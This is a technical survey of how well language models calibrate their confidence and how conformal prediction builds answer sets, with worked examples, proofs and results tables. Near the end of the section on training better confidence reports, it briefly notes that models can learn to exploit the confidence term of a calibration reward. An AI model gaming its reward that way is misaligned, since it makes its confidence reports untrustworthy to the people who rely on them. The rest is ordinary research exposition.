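With only two options, the top probability can't fall below 50% at any temperature. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) fitted a temperature of 3.3 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on two-option questions about latitude. That temperature lowers a probability of 99% to 80%.

### Instruction tuning and preference training

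In the early 2020s, researchers found that large pretrained models had fairly well-calibrated token probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several of these studies, along with evidence that later training damages calibration. The early result applies to models that few people now use directly, because most released models are trained further.

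The type of training affects a model's calibration. Suppose that, in contexts a model can't tell apart, the right continuation is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. Pretraining uses log loss, so if the model gives A a probability of p, its expected loss is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.7, the calibrated value. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for right answers. If it picks A with probability p and earns 1 for each right answer, its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. This is highest at p = 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty even though A is wrong 30% of the time.

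*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) develops the first half of this argument into a theory of when pretraining produces calibrated answers. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, but does not rule it out.

Preference training uses pairs of responses in which people or another model preferred one to the other. Xiao and colleagues argue that it makes models favour one response far more strongly than the people who compared them did, and that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions. In four preference-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they found ECEs between 0.142 and 0.201. They chose these models for their poor calibration, so the values are not typical. They left out the official Llama 3.1 8B partly because it was decently calibrated.

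Instruction tuning often damages calibration, but the result depends on how the developer does it. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions on sorting user requests into categories. Tuning worsened calibration in five of them and improved it in three. It lowered the ECE of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 0.220 to 0.085, but the tuned 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 had an ECE of 0.768, the worst of the 41 models in the study.

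Training after pretraining also can't be the only reason models state overly high confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prompted the base version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which had no instruction tuning, for answers and confidence figures. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, it got 39.7% right and was severely overconfident, with an ECE of 0.53. One proposed explanation is that models imitate how people write about certainty.

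*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that instruction-tuned models may still have a usable confidence signal but fail to express it in their text. The paper identified directions in base models' internal activations that correspond to confidence. Adding these directions to the activations of the instruction-tuned versions changed their stated confidence in all three model families tested.

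### Quantization

Shen had no full-precision versions of the quantized models to compare, so the study can't show how much of the overconfidence came from rounding the weights. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, isolated this effect in two Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They simulated rounding to different numbers of bits and read the option probabilities on 1,200 questions from four tests. They also tried averaging each option's probability over four orderings of the options, so that every option appeared once in every position:

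| Model | Bits | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | ECE, four orders averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16 | 49.4% | 67.6% | 0.182 | 0.032 |
| 0.6B | 6 | 51.2% | 67.9% | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| 0.6B | 4 | 35.1% | 68.3% | 0.332 | 0.087 |
| 1.7B | 16 | 67.4% | 91.4% | 0.240 | 0.084 |
| 1.7B | 6 | 68.3% | 92.6% | 0.242 | 0.097 |
| 1.7B | 4 | 61.8% | 90.2% | 0.284 | 0.086 |

Quantizing to eight or six bits did almost no harm. At four bits, expected calibration error (ECE) rose because accuracy fell while confidence stayed the same. At three bits, both models' accuracy was close to chance, but the smaller model's average confidence was still 77%.

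Shen's finding that confidence is much the same at every size concerns stated confidence, and it did not hold for the option probabilities in the table. These averaged 68% for the smaller model and 91% for the larger one, so at full precision the larger model was more accurate but worse calibrated.

Averaging predictions over four orders of the answer options needs no labelled questions, but it takes four passes through the model. It cancels the model's bias toward particular answer positions, which was very strong in the 4-bit version of the smaller model. It also raised that version's accuracy from 35.1% to 47.8% and its AUROC from 0.560 to 0.658, and rescaling a single confidence figure can't improve either.

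Other studies suggest that 4-bit quantization usually does less harm than Khan and colleagues found with the simplest rounding method on very small models. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, applied a widely used method to five models with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters and found mostly minor changes in calibration. Calibration stayed the same or got worse in two sizes of Qwen2.5, while it tended to improve in Mistral 7B.

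*Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) warns that average calibration measures can miss changes in how well confidence separates reliable answers from unreliable ones. At least the scale of the confidence scores seems correctable, since *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which recalibration after quantization succeeded. It makes sense to fit any correction on the quantized build that will run.

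### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which in larger models often makes their stated confidence better calibrated. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters, and found the reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. Qwen3 can answer with or without extended reasoning, and on the trivia test TriviaQA its ECE was 0.063 with reasoning and 0.207 without.

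Reasoning models were better calibrated mainly because they considered other answers and went back over earlier steps. When Yoon and colleagues removed these parts from one model's reasoning, its ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161. Ordinary step-by-step explanations, which lack these parts, did not consistently improve calibration. The advantage of reasoning models was also smaller in smaller models, so these results are probably too optimistic for a model that fits on a phone.

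More reasoning doesn't always improve calibration. Yoon and colleagues found no reliable gain from forcing the models to continue reasoning after they had finished. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that longer reasoning increased overconfidence, but their task was to judge experts' confidence in statements about climate and health, rather than confidence in one's own answers. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) also found that ECE rose with deeper reasoning, by seven points for OpenAI's o3-mini, but that analysis covered only questions that a model got wrong at every depth, where any rise in confidence increases ECE.

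Reasoning also distorts the probability of the final answer. The text before the answer usually determines what it will be, so the answer's tokens get probabilities close to 1. Damani and colleagues measured this in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that they had trained to reason. On HotpotQA, the token probabilities had an ECE of 0.36, and the model's stated confidence was almost equally miscalibrated. But the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, against 0.50 for the stated confidence, so only the token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well enough to be worth rescaling.

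### Training a model to report better confidence

Further training can improve both the scale of confidence and its ranking of answers. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to reproduce correct answers. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, rewarded it for them, and DPO, a form of preference training, used pairs of better and worse answers. For classification tasks, the confidence score was the probability of the chosen label. For open questions, the team asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". These are averages over seven tests:

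| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Only supervised fine-tuning clearly improved AUROC. It also made confidence thresholds useful on TriviaQA. Before fine-tuning, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions below it only from 25% to 31%, because almost all confidence values were near 0 or 1. After fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. However, the training data covered the same seven tests, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

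This experiment is weak evidence for Xie and colleagues' argument that reinforcement learning causes overconfidence. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, and more of it lowered ECE by 2.8 points, about as much as accuracy rose. The results do support adding a round of supervised fine-tuning at the end. The source of the training text matters too. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, training on the dataset's solutions lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%.

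Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, which reduced ECE to between 0.024 and 0.065 on new questions from the same tests, compared with 0.060 to 0.113 after temperature scaling. On ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data, temperature scaling did slightly better for two of the four models. Temperature scaling also takes much less computation, since it fits one number and leaves the model unchanged.

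Training harder on so little data can bring back some of the overconfidence. In a second version, Xiao and colleagues also trained the models on the text of the questions. The accuracy of Tulu, a variant of Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 62% to 83% on the tests it had trained on but was no higher than in the first version on ARC-Challenge. Its ECE was 0.090, compared with 0.024 in the first version, despite an added penalty for miscalibration. This is only indirect evidence about small datasets, because the team changed what the models learned from but not the number of questions. When they trained on the miscalibration penalty alone, the model ended up guessing at random, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

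Damani and colleagues avoid that outcome by rewarding correctness and calibration together. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model reason, answer and state a confidence q. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

reward = y − (q − y)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Since p² grows with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward in a different way, by averaging over users with different risk tolerances.

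Log loss would not work in place of the squared error, because the model could score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated at 60% confidence, would have an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% confidence would get 0.

The team trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, from some of which they had removed the relevant paragraphs. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets:

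| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correctness got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same values it would have if it always stated 100% confidence. Rescaling its confidence scores could not have made them useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. RLCR raised AUROC to 0.69 and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other datasets, RLCR's confidence scores still ranked correct answers above wrong ones well, but they were less well calibrated, and an ECE of 0.21 is high enough to need a correction fitted to the new task. In a separate run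 on mathematics problems, ECE was 0.26 with the correctness reward and 0.10 with the calibration reward.

Several later methods build on the same idea. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a version of the Brier score for supervised fine-tuning, so it needs no reinforcement learning. *CALIBER* (2026) trains the model to estimate how likely it is to solve the problem before it reasons, and how likely its answer is to be right afterwards. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses stated confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested a wider family of rewards and found that models can learn to exploit the confidence term on practical datasets, so the reward still needs to be chosen carefully.

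## How does conformal prediction turn a score into a set of answers?

Conformal prediction picks the cutoff that decides which options enter the set. It doesn't change the model's confidence, unlike temperature scaling and Platt scaling. The sets contain the correct answer at the chosen rate even if the probabilities are badly miscalibrated, but they can be too large to be useful.

Vovk, Gammerman and colleagues developed the method in the late 1990s, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024). Their original version refits the model for every candidate answer to every new question, which would take far too much computation with a language model. Split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002, uses one fixed model and needs only a batch of labelled questions.

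### The algorithm

The user first chooses α, the share of questions on which the set may miss the correct answer. For 90% set coverage, α is 0.1. The method also needs a nonconformity score, a number that is higher the worse an answer fits the question. The simplest one, LAC, is one minus the option's probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the procedure, which for multiple-choice questions is:

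1. Compute the score of the correct answer to each of n labelled questions.
2. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold. If k is greater than n, the threshold is infinite.
3. For each new question, return every option whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Papers call the labelled questions the calibration set, which is confusing because this procedure doesn't calibrate the model's confidence.

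Suppose that, on nine labelled questions, a model assigns the correct answers probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.01. The LAC scores are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.70, 0.95 and 0.99. With α = 0.2, k is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8. The eighth smallest score is 0.95, so an option enters the set if its probability is at least 0.05.

Here are the set sizes for three new questions, with two other values of α for comparison:

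| Option probabilities | α = 0.3 (cutoff 0.30) | α = 0.2 (cutoff 0.05) | α = 0.1 (cutoff 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The cutoff depends on the questions where the model gave the correct answer the lowest probability. At α = 0.1, it comes from the one question whose correct answer had a probability of 0.01, and every set contains all four options. At α = 0.05, k is 10 but there are only nine scores, so every set must again contain all four options. A finite cutoff requires at least 1/α − 1 labelled questions, which is 9 for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

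### Why the sets reach the chosen coverage

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the labelled questions and the new one would not change their joint distribution. Drawing them all at random from the same pool is enough. The proof is short, and the nine-question example shows each step:

1. The set contains the correct answer exactly when that answer's score is no higher than the threshold.
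2. The nine labelled questions and the new one give ten correct-answer scores. Because the questions are exchangeable and the same formula produced every score, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10, assuming no ties.
3. The new score is at or below the eighth smallest of the other nine exactly when its rank among the ten is 8 or lower. The probability of that is 8/10, which is the 80% coverage the user chose.

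With n labelled questions, the same argument gives a coverage of k/(n + 1). Rounding up to get k adds less than one, so:

1 − α ≤ probability that the set contains the correct answer ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper bound means the sets are no larger than needed to reach the coverage with the given scores. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) has 2/(n + 2) in place of 1/(n + 1) only because its n also counts the data used to fit the model, which is half of the total.

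Ties can only raise coverage, so the lower bound still holds but the upper bound may not. If every option has the same score, every set contains every option and coverage is 100%. Ties are rare with option probabilities but common with agreement among ten samples, which has only eleven possible values. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores, which restores the upper bound.

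The proof doesn't assume that the model is right 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.9, or even that it is better than guessing. Miscalibration therefore can't break the coverage guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise. With random scores and α = 0.1, each option would enter the set about 90% of the time, so the average set for a four-option question would hold about 3.6 options and give the user almost no information.

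The proof requires labelled and new questions to be treated the same way. If a user fits Platt scaling on 200 labelled questions and then computes the threshold from the same 200, their scores are no longer exchangeable with the new question's score, because the correction was fitted to the labelled answers. The simplest remedy is to fit the correction on some of the labelled questions and compute the threshold from the rest. Exchangeability can also fail when people start asking different kinds of questions after deployment.

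### How many labelled questions are enough?

The guarantee holds on average over all the batches of labelled questions that a user could have drawn. The user has only one batch, and the threshold computed from it fixes the system's long-run coverage, which may be above or below the target.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out how much this coverage varies when the questions are independent draws from one distribution. If no scores tie, it follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, the same distribution as the k-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. For a target of 90%, this gives:

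| Labelled questions | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 23% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 16% |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 2% |

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 labelled questions, which usually keeps coverage between 88% and 92%. Many users of small models will have fewer. With 200 questions, the number in each set Shen used to fit confidence corrections, about one system in six would have long-run coverage below 88%.

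A user who can't accept that risk can choose a higher threshold. With 200 questions and α = 0.1, the standard procedure takes the 181st smallest score. Taking the 186th instead gives a more than 90% chance that long-run coverage is at least 90%, but makes the sets somewhat larger.

Measured coverage also varies because the test questions are a sample. A formula in the tutorial by Angelopoulos and Bates combines both sources of variation. With 200 TruthfulQA questions used for calibration and the remaining 617 for testing, it gives a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so a measured coverage of 87% is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

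### Three nonconformity scores

Any score gives the same coverage guarantee, but the choice affects which options enter the sets. Three scores are common for questions with a fixed list of options. Let p(y) be the probability of option y, above(y) the total probability of the options ranked higher, and rank(y) its position in that ranking:

LAC: s(y) = 1 − p(y)

APS: s(y) = above(y) + u × p(y)

RAPS: s(y) = above(y) + u × p(y) + λ × max(0, rank(y) − k_reg)

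APS stands for adaptive prediction sets, and RAPS stands for regularized adaptive prediction sets. In the simple version of APS, u is 1, so an option's score is its own probability plus the probabilities of all options ranked above it. In the original version, u is a new random number between 0 and 1 for each question. In RAPS, λ sets the size of the penalty, and k_reg sets the rank after which it starts.

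For option probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, with u = 1, λ = 0.1 and k_reg = 2, the scores are:

| Score | 0.40 option | 0.30 option | 0.20 option | 0.10 option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| APS | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| RAPS | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

*Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) derives APS from the case where the true probabilities are known. To cover 90% of cases, you would add options from the most probable down until their total reached 90%. If the probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the set would contain the first two options. A model's probabilities may be wrong, so APS replaces the 90% with a threshold chosen using labelled questions. If sets holding 93% of the model's probability contain the correct answer for 90% of those questions, the threshold is 93%.

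The value of u can make a large difference. LAC needs only the probability of the correct answer, but APS also needs the probabilities of the options above it. Suppose that, in the nine-question example, the six correct answers with probabilities of 0.60 or more were the model's top choices. The one with 0.30 came second to an option with 0.50, the one with 0.05 came third behind 0.60 and 0.33, and the one with 0.01 came last. With u = 1, the eighth smallest APS score is 0.99. With u fixed at one half, to imitate an average random draw, it is 0.955. The set sizes at α = 0.2 are:

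| Option probabilities | LAC | APS, u = 1 | APS, u = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

With u = 1, the sets no longer show which questions are hard. A correct answer with a probability of 0.99 has an APS score of 0.99, about the same as a correct answer at the bottom of the ranking, so the model's most confident correct answers raise the threshold. A random u prevents this by counting only part of the option's own probability. But the same question can then get different sets in two runs, and some sets can be empty. Angelopoulos and Bates say people usually leave out the randomization in practice, so APS set sizes from two papers may not be comparable.

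RAPS addresses a problem that APS has with long lists of options. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) observed in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* that the order of the unlikely classes is mostly random. If some correct answers are far down the list, APS has to include many wrong classes to reach them. For one classifier on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, APS sets at 90% coverage held 19 classes on average and RAPS sets held 2. A four-option question has no long list of unlikely answers, so RAPS should help much less there.

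### When LAC gives the smallest sets

LAC takes its name from *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* by Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016). The paper proves that if the probabilities are the true ones, keeping every option above a single cutoff, as LAC does, gives the smallest average set size of any rule with the same coverage. The theorem assumes that no large group of correct answers has a probability exactly at the cutoff.

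Adding an option to a set increases its size by one, but increases coverage by the probability that the option is correct. So the best way to reach a coverage target while keeping sets small is to add the most probable options first, across all questions, and stop when the target is reached.

Given a question's full text, the true probability of each option is 1 or 0, because only one answer is correct. The theorem is more useful if we condition on the model's four probabilities instead of the text. An option's true probability is then the share of questions with those same four probabilities on which that option is correct. If the model's probabilities match these shares for all four options, LAC gives the smallest average sets of any rule that uses only those probabilities, but calibration of the top answer alone does not guarantee this.

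Few small models meet this condition, so LAC may not be the best choice for them. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove a weaker result for estimated probabilities. The average size of LAC sets approaches the minimum as the estimated probabilities approach the true ones and the calibration set grows.

LAC can also return empty sets. If a model gets 92% of questions right and the target is 90%, always returning the top option would exceed the target. LAC lowers coverage to 90% by returning no options on some questions. Sadinle and colleagues suggest filling empty sets with an ordinary classifier's answer, which can only raise coverage.

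### Coverage on average and coverage for each question

The guarantee applies to the average over all questions, which statisticians call marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is a stronger property that requires the sets to reach the target for each kind of question, or even each individual question. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25.

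LAC can keep its average set size small by covering hard questions less often than easy ones. Suppose the four options have probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 of being correct on half of the questions, and 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 on the other half. To reach 80% coverage, LAC uses a cutoff of 0.30, which gives one option for the easy questions and two for the hard ones, or 1.5 on average. Overall coverage is 83.5%, but it is 97% on the easy questions and only 70% on the hard ones. Reaching 80% on both kinds takes three options for the hard questions, which raises the average size to 2.

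Romano and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations with ten classes and a 90% target. In the part of the data where coverage was lowest, a single probability cutoff stayed well below 90% even with the true probabilities. APS reached the target there with the true probabilities and came close with estimated ones, but its sets were slightly larger. Undercoverage on hard questions is a serious problem for a system that abstains on large sets if some of those questions still get small sets, because the user will trust those small sets.

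No method can guarantee coverage for every individual question without further assumptions, unless its sets are nearly useless. Vovk proved this for classification, building on work by Lei and Wasserman. The argument, in the form that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates give, goes like this for a 90% guarantee:

1. Choose any question and any one of its options. Imagine a second world that is the same as ours except that a tiny share ε of all questions consists of this exact question, with the chosen option as its correct answer.
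2. The guarantee has to hold in every possible world. In the second world, the method must therefore include the chosen option in the question's set at least 90% of the time.
3. The n labelled questions would reveal which world we are in with a probability of at most nε. In our world, the method must therefore include the option at least 90% − nε of the time.
4. Since ε can be as small as we like, the method must include the option at least 90% of the time. The same is true of every other option, so a four-option question gets a set of at least 3.6 options on average.

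Random noise gives the same average size. The theorem applies when no single question has a positive probability of appearing, which isn't strictly true of written text. But Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates cite an extension to cases where each question has only a tiny probability, and most questions people type will probably never recur word for word.

A weaker goal is to reach the target in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the questions. A crude way to do this is to run ordinary conformal prediction with α × δ in place of α. Even if all the misses fall in one such group, its miss rate is then at most α. But guaranteeing 95% coverage in every group of at least 10% of the questions this way requires 99.5% coverage overall, which usually means very large sets. Barber and colleagues prove that, for numerical predictions, no method can do essentially better.

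If the user names the groups in advance, Vovk's method computes a separate threshold for each group from its own labelled questions, which guarantees the target coverage in every group. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists this among several ways around the impossibility result, along with guarantees for each label. In a multiple-choice test, the labels are the answer letters. If a model is biased toward one letter, as Jais is toward C, its sets can miss correct answers at the other letters more often. Separate thresholds for A to D would protect against this.

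Separate thresholds require many more labelled questions. For 90% coverage in each of MMLU's 57 subjects, we need at least nine questions per subject, or 513 in total, just to make the thresholds finite. With only nine questions, a subject's long-run coverage would still have a standard deviation of nine percentage points, and its threshold would be the score of the correct answer that the model rated lowest.

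## Does miscalibration itself make prediction sets larger?

Correcting a model's overconfidence with temperature scaling leaves the average size of LAC sets almost unchanged and usually makes APS sets larger. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, but a study of two small language models found the same for LAC. Miscalibration can still enlarge the sets if it puts the options in the wrong order, which a single temperature can't fix.

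### Why researchers expected calibration to shrink the sets

The claim that miscalibration causes large sets comes from early work on image classifiers. Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the probabilities these models give to unlikely classes are often badly miscalibrated, "leading to large sets". *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (Huang, Xi and colleagues, 2023) made the same claim about predicted probabilities in general.

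Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the large sets mostly to the nearly random ranking of the unlikely classes, which dividing all the scores by one number can't fix. They had rescaled the classifiers' probabilities before building any sets, and the APS sets were still large.

Huang and colleagues got smaller prediction sets by keeping only the highest probability and using rankings in place of the others. This suggests that the lower probabilities are unreliable, but it doesn't show that rescaling them would help.

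*PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (Park, Matni and colleagues, 2020) provides the best experimental support for the claim. Like LAC, their method keeps every class whose probability is above a single cutoff. They tested it on an ImageNet classifier, using 20,000 labelled images to choose the cutoff. The target was 99% coverage, with at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing it because of an unlucky batch of labelled images. Applying temperature scaling first noticeably reduced the size of the largest sets.

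They saw a bigger improvement when predicting the movements of a simulated running robot. They fitted a separate correction for each of 20 time steps, so they could widen the predictions for some steps relative to others. A single temperature for a language model doesn't allow this kind of relative adjustment.

### With two options, temperature changes nothing

Tripling the raw scores in the question about planets changed both the option probabilities and the cutoff. With two options, these changes cancel exactly under LAC at any temperature. If m is an option's raw score minus the other's, the option's probability at temperature T is σ(m/T), where σ is the sigmoid function.

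1. For any positive T, σ(m/T) rises with m. If one option has a higher probability than another before scaling, it also does afterwards, even if the two options belong to different questions.
2. The LAC cutoff is the probability of one particular correct answer among the labelled questions. Since scaling keeps all the options in order, the same answer supplies the cutoff at every temperature.
3. A new option enters the set if its probability is at least as high as that answer's. This comparison has the same result at every temperature, so every set stays the same.

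Researchers fitted a temperature of 3.3 for Gemma 3 on two-option questions. If the cutoff for including an option was 30% before scaling, scaling at this temperature raises it to 44%. An option at 35% rises to 45% and stays in the set, while an option at 25% rises to 42% and stays out. A model could therefore go from severe overconfidence to perfect calibration without any change in its prediction sets.

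The proof relies on the fact that a conformal predictor depends only on the order of the scores, not their actual values, as *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (2016) points out.

The proof also assumes that the user recomputes the cutoff after scaling. Keeping the old cutoff can sharply reduce coverage. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) found that mismatched temperature or quantization settings lowered average coverage from 90.2% to 63.9% in eight small models.

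### With three options, the order can change

With two options, an option's probability determines the other one's. With three, the rest of the probability can be split in different ways, and the split affects what scaling does. At temperature T, each option's new probability is its old one raised to the power 1/T, divided by the total for that question. At T = 2, this means taking square roots:

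| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.464, 0.268, 0.268 |
| Question 2 | 0.800, 0.190, 0.010 | 0.625, 0.305, 0.070 |

The second option of question 1 has a higher probability than the second option of question 2 at temperature 1 (0.200 versus 0.190), but a lower one at temperature 2 (0.268 versus 0.305). The order within each question doesn't change, but LAC uses one cutoff for all questions, so the order across questions also matters.

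Changing the temperature can make the sets smaller or larger. Suppose the cutoff must be low enough to admit the second option of question 2. At temperature 1, the cutoff must be 0.190 or less, which also admits all three options of question 1, so the two sets contain five options in total. At temperature 2, a cutoff of 0.305 is low enough and admits only the top option of question 1, so the total is three. If the cutoff must instead admit the second option of question 1, the total is four at temperature 1 and five at temperature 2.

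Temperature therefore changes what LAC compares. At very low temperatures, the order across questions depends on how far an option's raw score is below the top score in its own question. At very high temperatures, it depends on how far the score is above the question's average. If there are K options, an option has raw score z and the average raw score is z̄, then for large T:

probability ≈ (1/K) × (1 + (z − z̄)/T)

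In question 2, the second option is far behind the top option but well above the average, because the model has almost ruled out the third. Softening therefore moves the second option up.

Park and colleagues use a similar example to explain why temperature scaling can help. They expected calibration to improve the order across questions, and their smaller sets supported this. But temperature scaling fits T to make the probabilities match observed accuracy, so the new order may not give smaller sets.

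### Good calibration does not guarantee small sets

If a model's scores are unrelated to the correct answer, its prediction sets must include at least 90% of the options on average to reach 90% coverage, even if the model is well calibrated. Suppose the correct letter is random and a model gives each of four options a probability of 25% on every question. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated for all four options, and its ECE is zero. Under LAC, all the options tie, so every set contains all four.

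A badly calibrated model can also have the smallest useful sets. If a model always assigns 28% probability to the correct option and 24% to each of the three wrong ones, its top answer is always right, but its ECE is 0.72. The cutoff is 28%, so every set contains only the correct answer.

Miscalibration can still make LAC sets larger in one sense. Sadinle and colleagues proved that LAC gives the smallest average sets when the probabilities are true, and Shorinwa and colleagues cite this result as a benefit of conformal prediction for language models. If we could replace each question's four probabilities with the shares of similar questions on which each option is correct, the average LAC set would shrink or stay the same size, because the original sets are among the alternatives the theorem covers.

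Such a correction would have to fix much more than overconfidence. For example, a model might favour the letter A by a fixed amount. Correct answers at the other letters then get probabilities that are too low, which lowers the cutoff and lets more wrong answers into the sets. Removing this bias, which temperature scaling can't do, could change which option comes first and make the sets much smaller.

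A few hundred labelled questions are not enough to estimate the true shares for every combination of four probabilities, but users can test whether a simple correction of the scale makes the sets smaller.

### Calibration and set size in image classifiers

Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, ran this test on six image classifiers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small images in 10 and 100 classes. In the main experiment, the researchers used 10% of the held-out images to fit the temperature, another 10% to compute the conformal threshold, and the rest to measure the sets. They repeated this with 100 random splits. These are the average set sizes before and after temperature scaling, at a target coverage of 90%:

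| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Temperature | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 78.3% | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 1.02 | 2.73 → 2.76 | 9.6 → 11.3 | 4.70 → 4.88 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 80.9% | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 76.1% | 1.47 | 2.13 → 2.06 | 4.26 → 6.51 | 2.98 → 4.27 |
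| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 94.6% | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 95.3% | 1.80 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 1.03 → 1.11 | 0.94 → 1.05 |

Some LAC sets grew and others shrank, by at most 0.07 classes. APS and RAPS sets grew in all six cases. The effect was small on CIFAR-10, where the top class is correct more than 90% of the time and scaling can't change which class ranks first.

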